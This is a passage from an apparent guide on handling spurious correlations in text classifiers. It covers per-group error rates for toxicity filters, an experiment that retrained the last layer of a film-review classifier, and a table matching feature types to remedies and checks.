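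Which of these classifiers is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure. False alarms may matter most on a forum that deletes comments automatically, while missed abuse may matter more on one that sends suspicious comments to a moderator. Developers should therefore report both error rates for each group.

Reading UNMASK's patterns before using them also helps, because the pipeline listed insults such as "idiot" alongside mentions of religion. The two kinds need different treatment because only the insults usually make a comment more toxic.

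### When to leave a correlation alone

Every remedy costs time, and many cost accuracy on familiar data, so there is no point in repairing a correlation that does no damage.

Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of a film-review classifier to remove any reliance on sentiment words, although their edit test had found no such reliance. Accuracy on IMDB went from 92.1% to 91.9%. It rose by about a point on a second set of film reviews, but fell by nearly a point on Yelp reviews and by almost 4 points on tweets. They ran this experiment only once, but the results give no reason to balance words that express the label. If such a classifier misreads "not excellent", adding negated and sarcastic reviews to the training data addresses the fault more directly.

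| Kind of feature | Remedy to try first | Check that it worked | When to leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant and easy to detect, such as the food or added punctuation | Balance or reweight by feature and label | Swap the feature; predictions should stay the same | The classifier doesn't rely on it, or the association is stable and errors are cheap |
| Irrelevant but hard to edit, such as a hospital's writing style | Reweight by the recorded attribute, or use the penalty that matches the causal direction | Compare predictions in the way the causal direction requires, then edit a small sample | The classifier will only see the same hospitals, with a similar mix of patients |
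| Mention of a social group | Retrain the last layer on balanced groups | Swap the group where the label allows it; report false alarms and missed abuse for each group | Swapping groups doesn't change predictions and both error rates are similar across groups |
| Necessary, such as negation or word overlap | Add examples of rare combinations, or use product of experts; don't erase the feature | Keep the feature and change the context so that the label changes | The classifier passes this test on several kinds of context |
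| Expresses the label, such as "delicious" or "idiot" | Add negated, quoted and sarcastic uses | Keep the word and reverse the meaning around it | Usually, if the classifier also reads the context |
| General knowledge, such as people liking gifts | Add texts that state exceptions, or let the classifier decline to answer | Test texts that contradict the usual assumption | The classifier uses it only when the text gives no better evidence |
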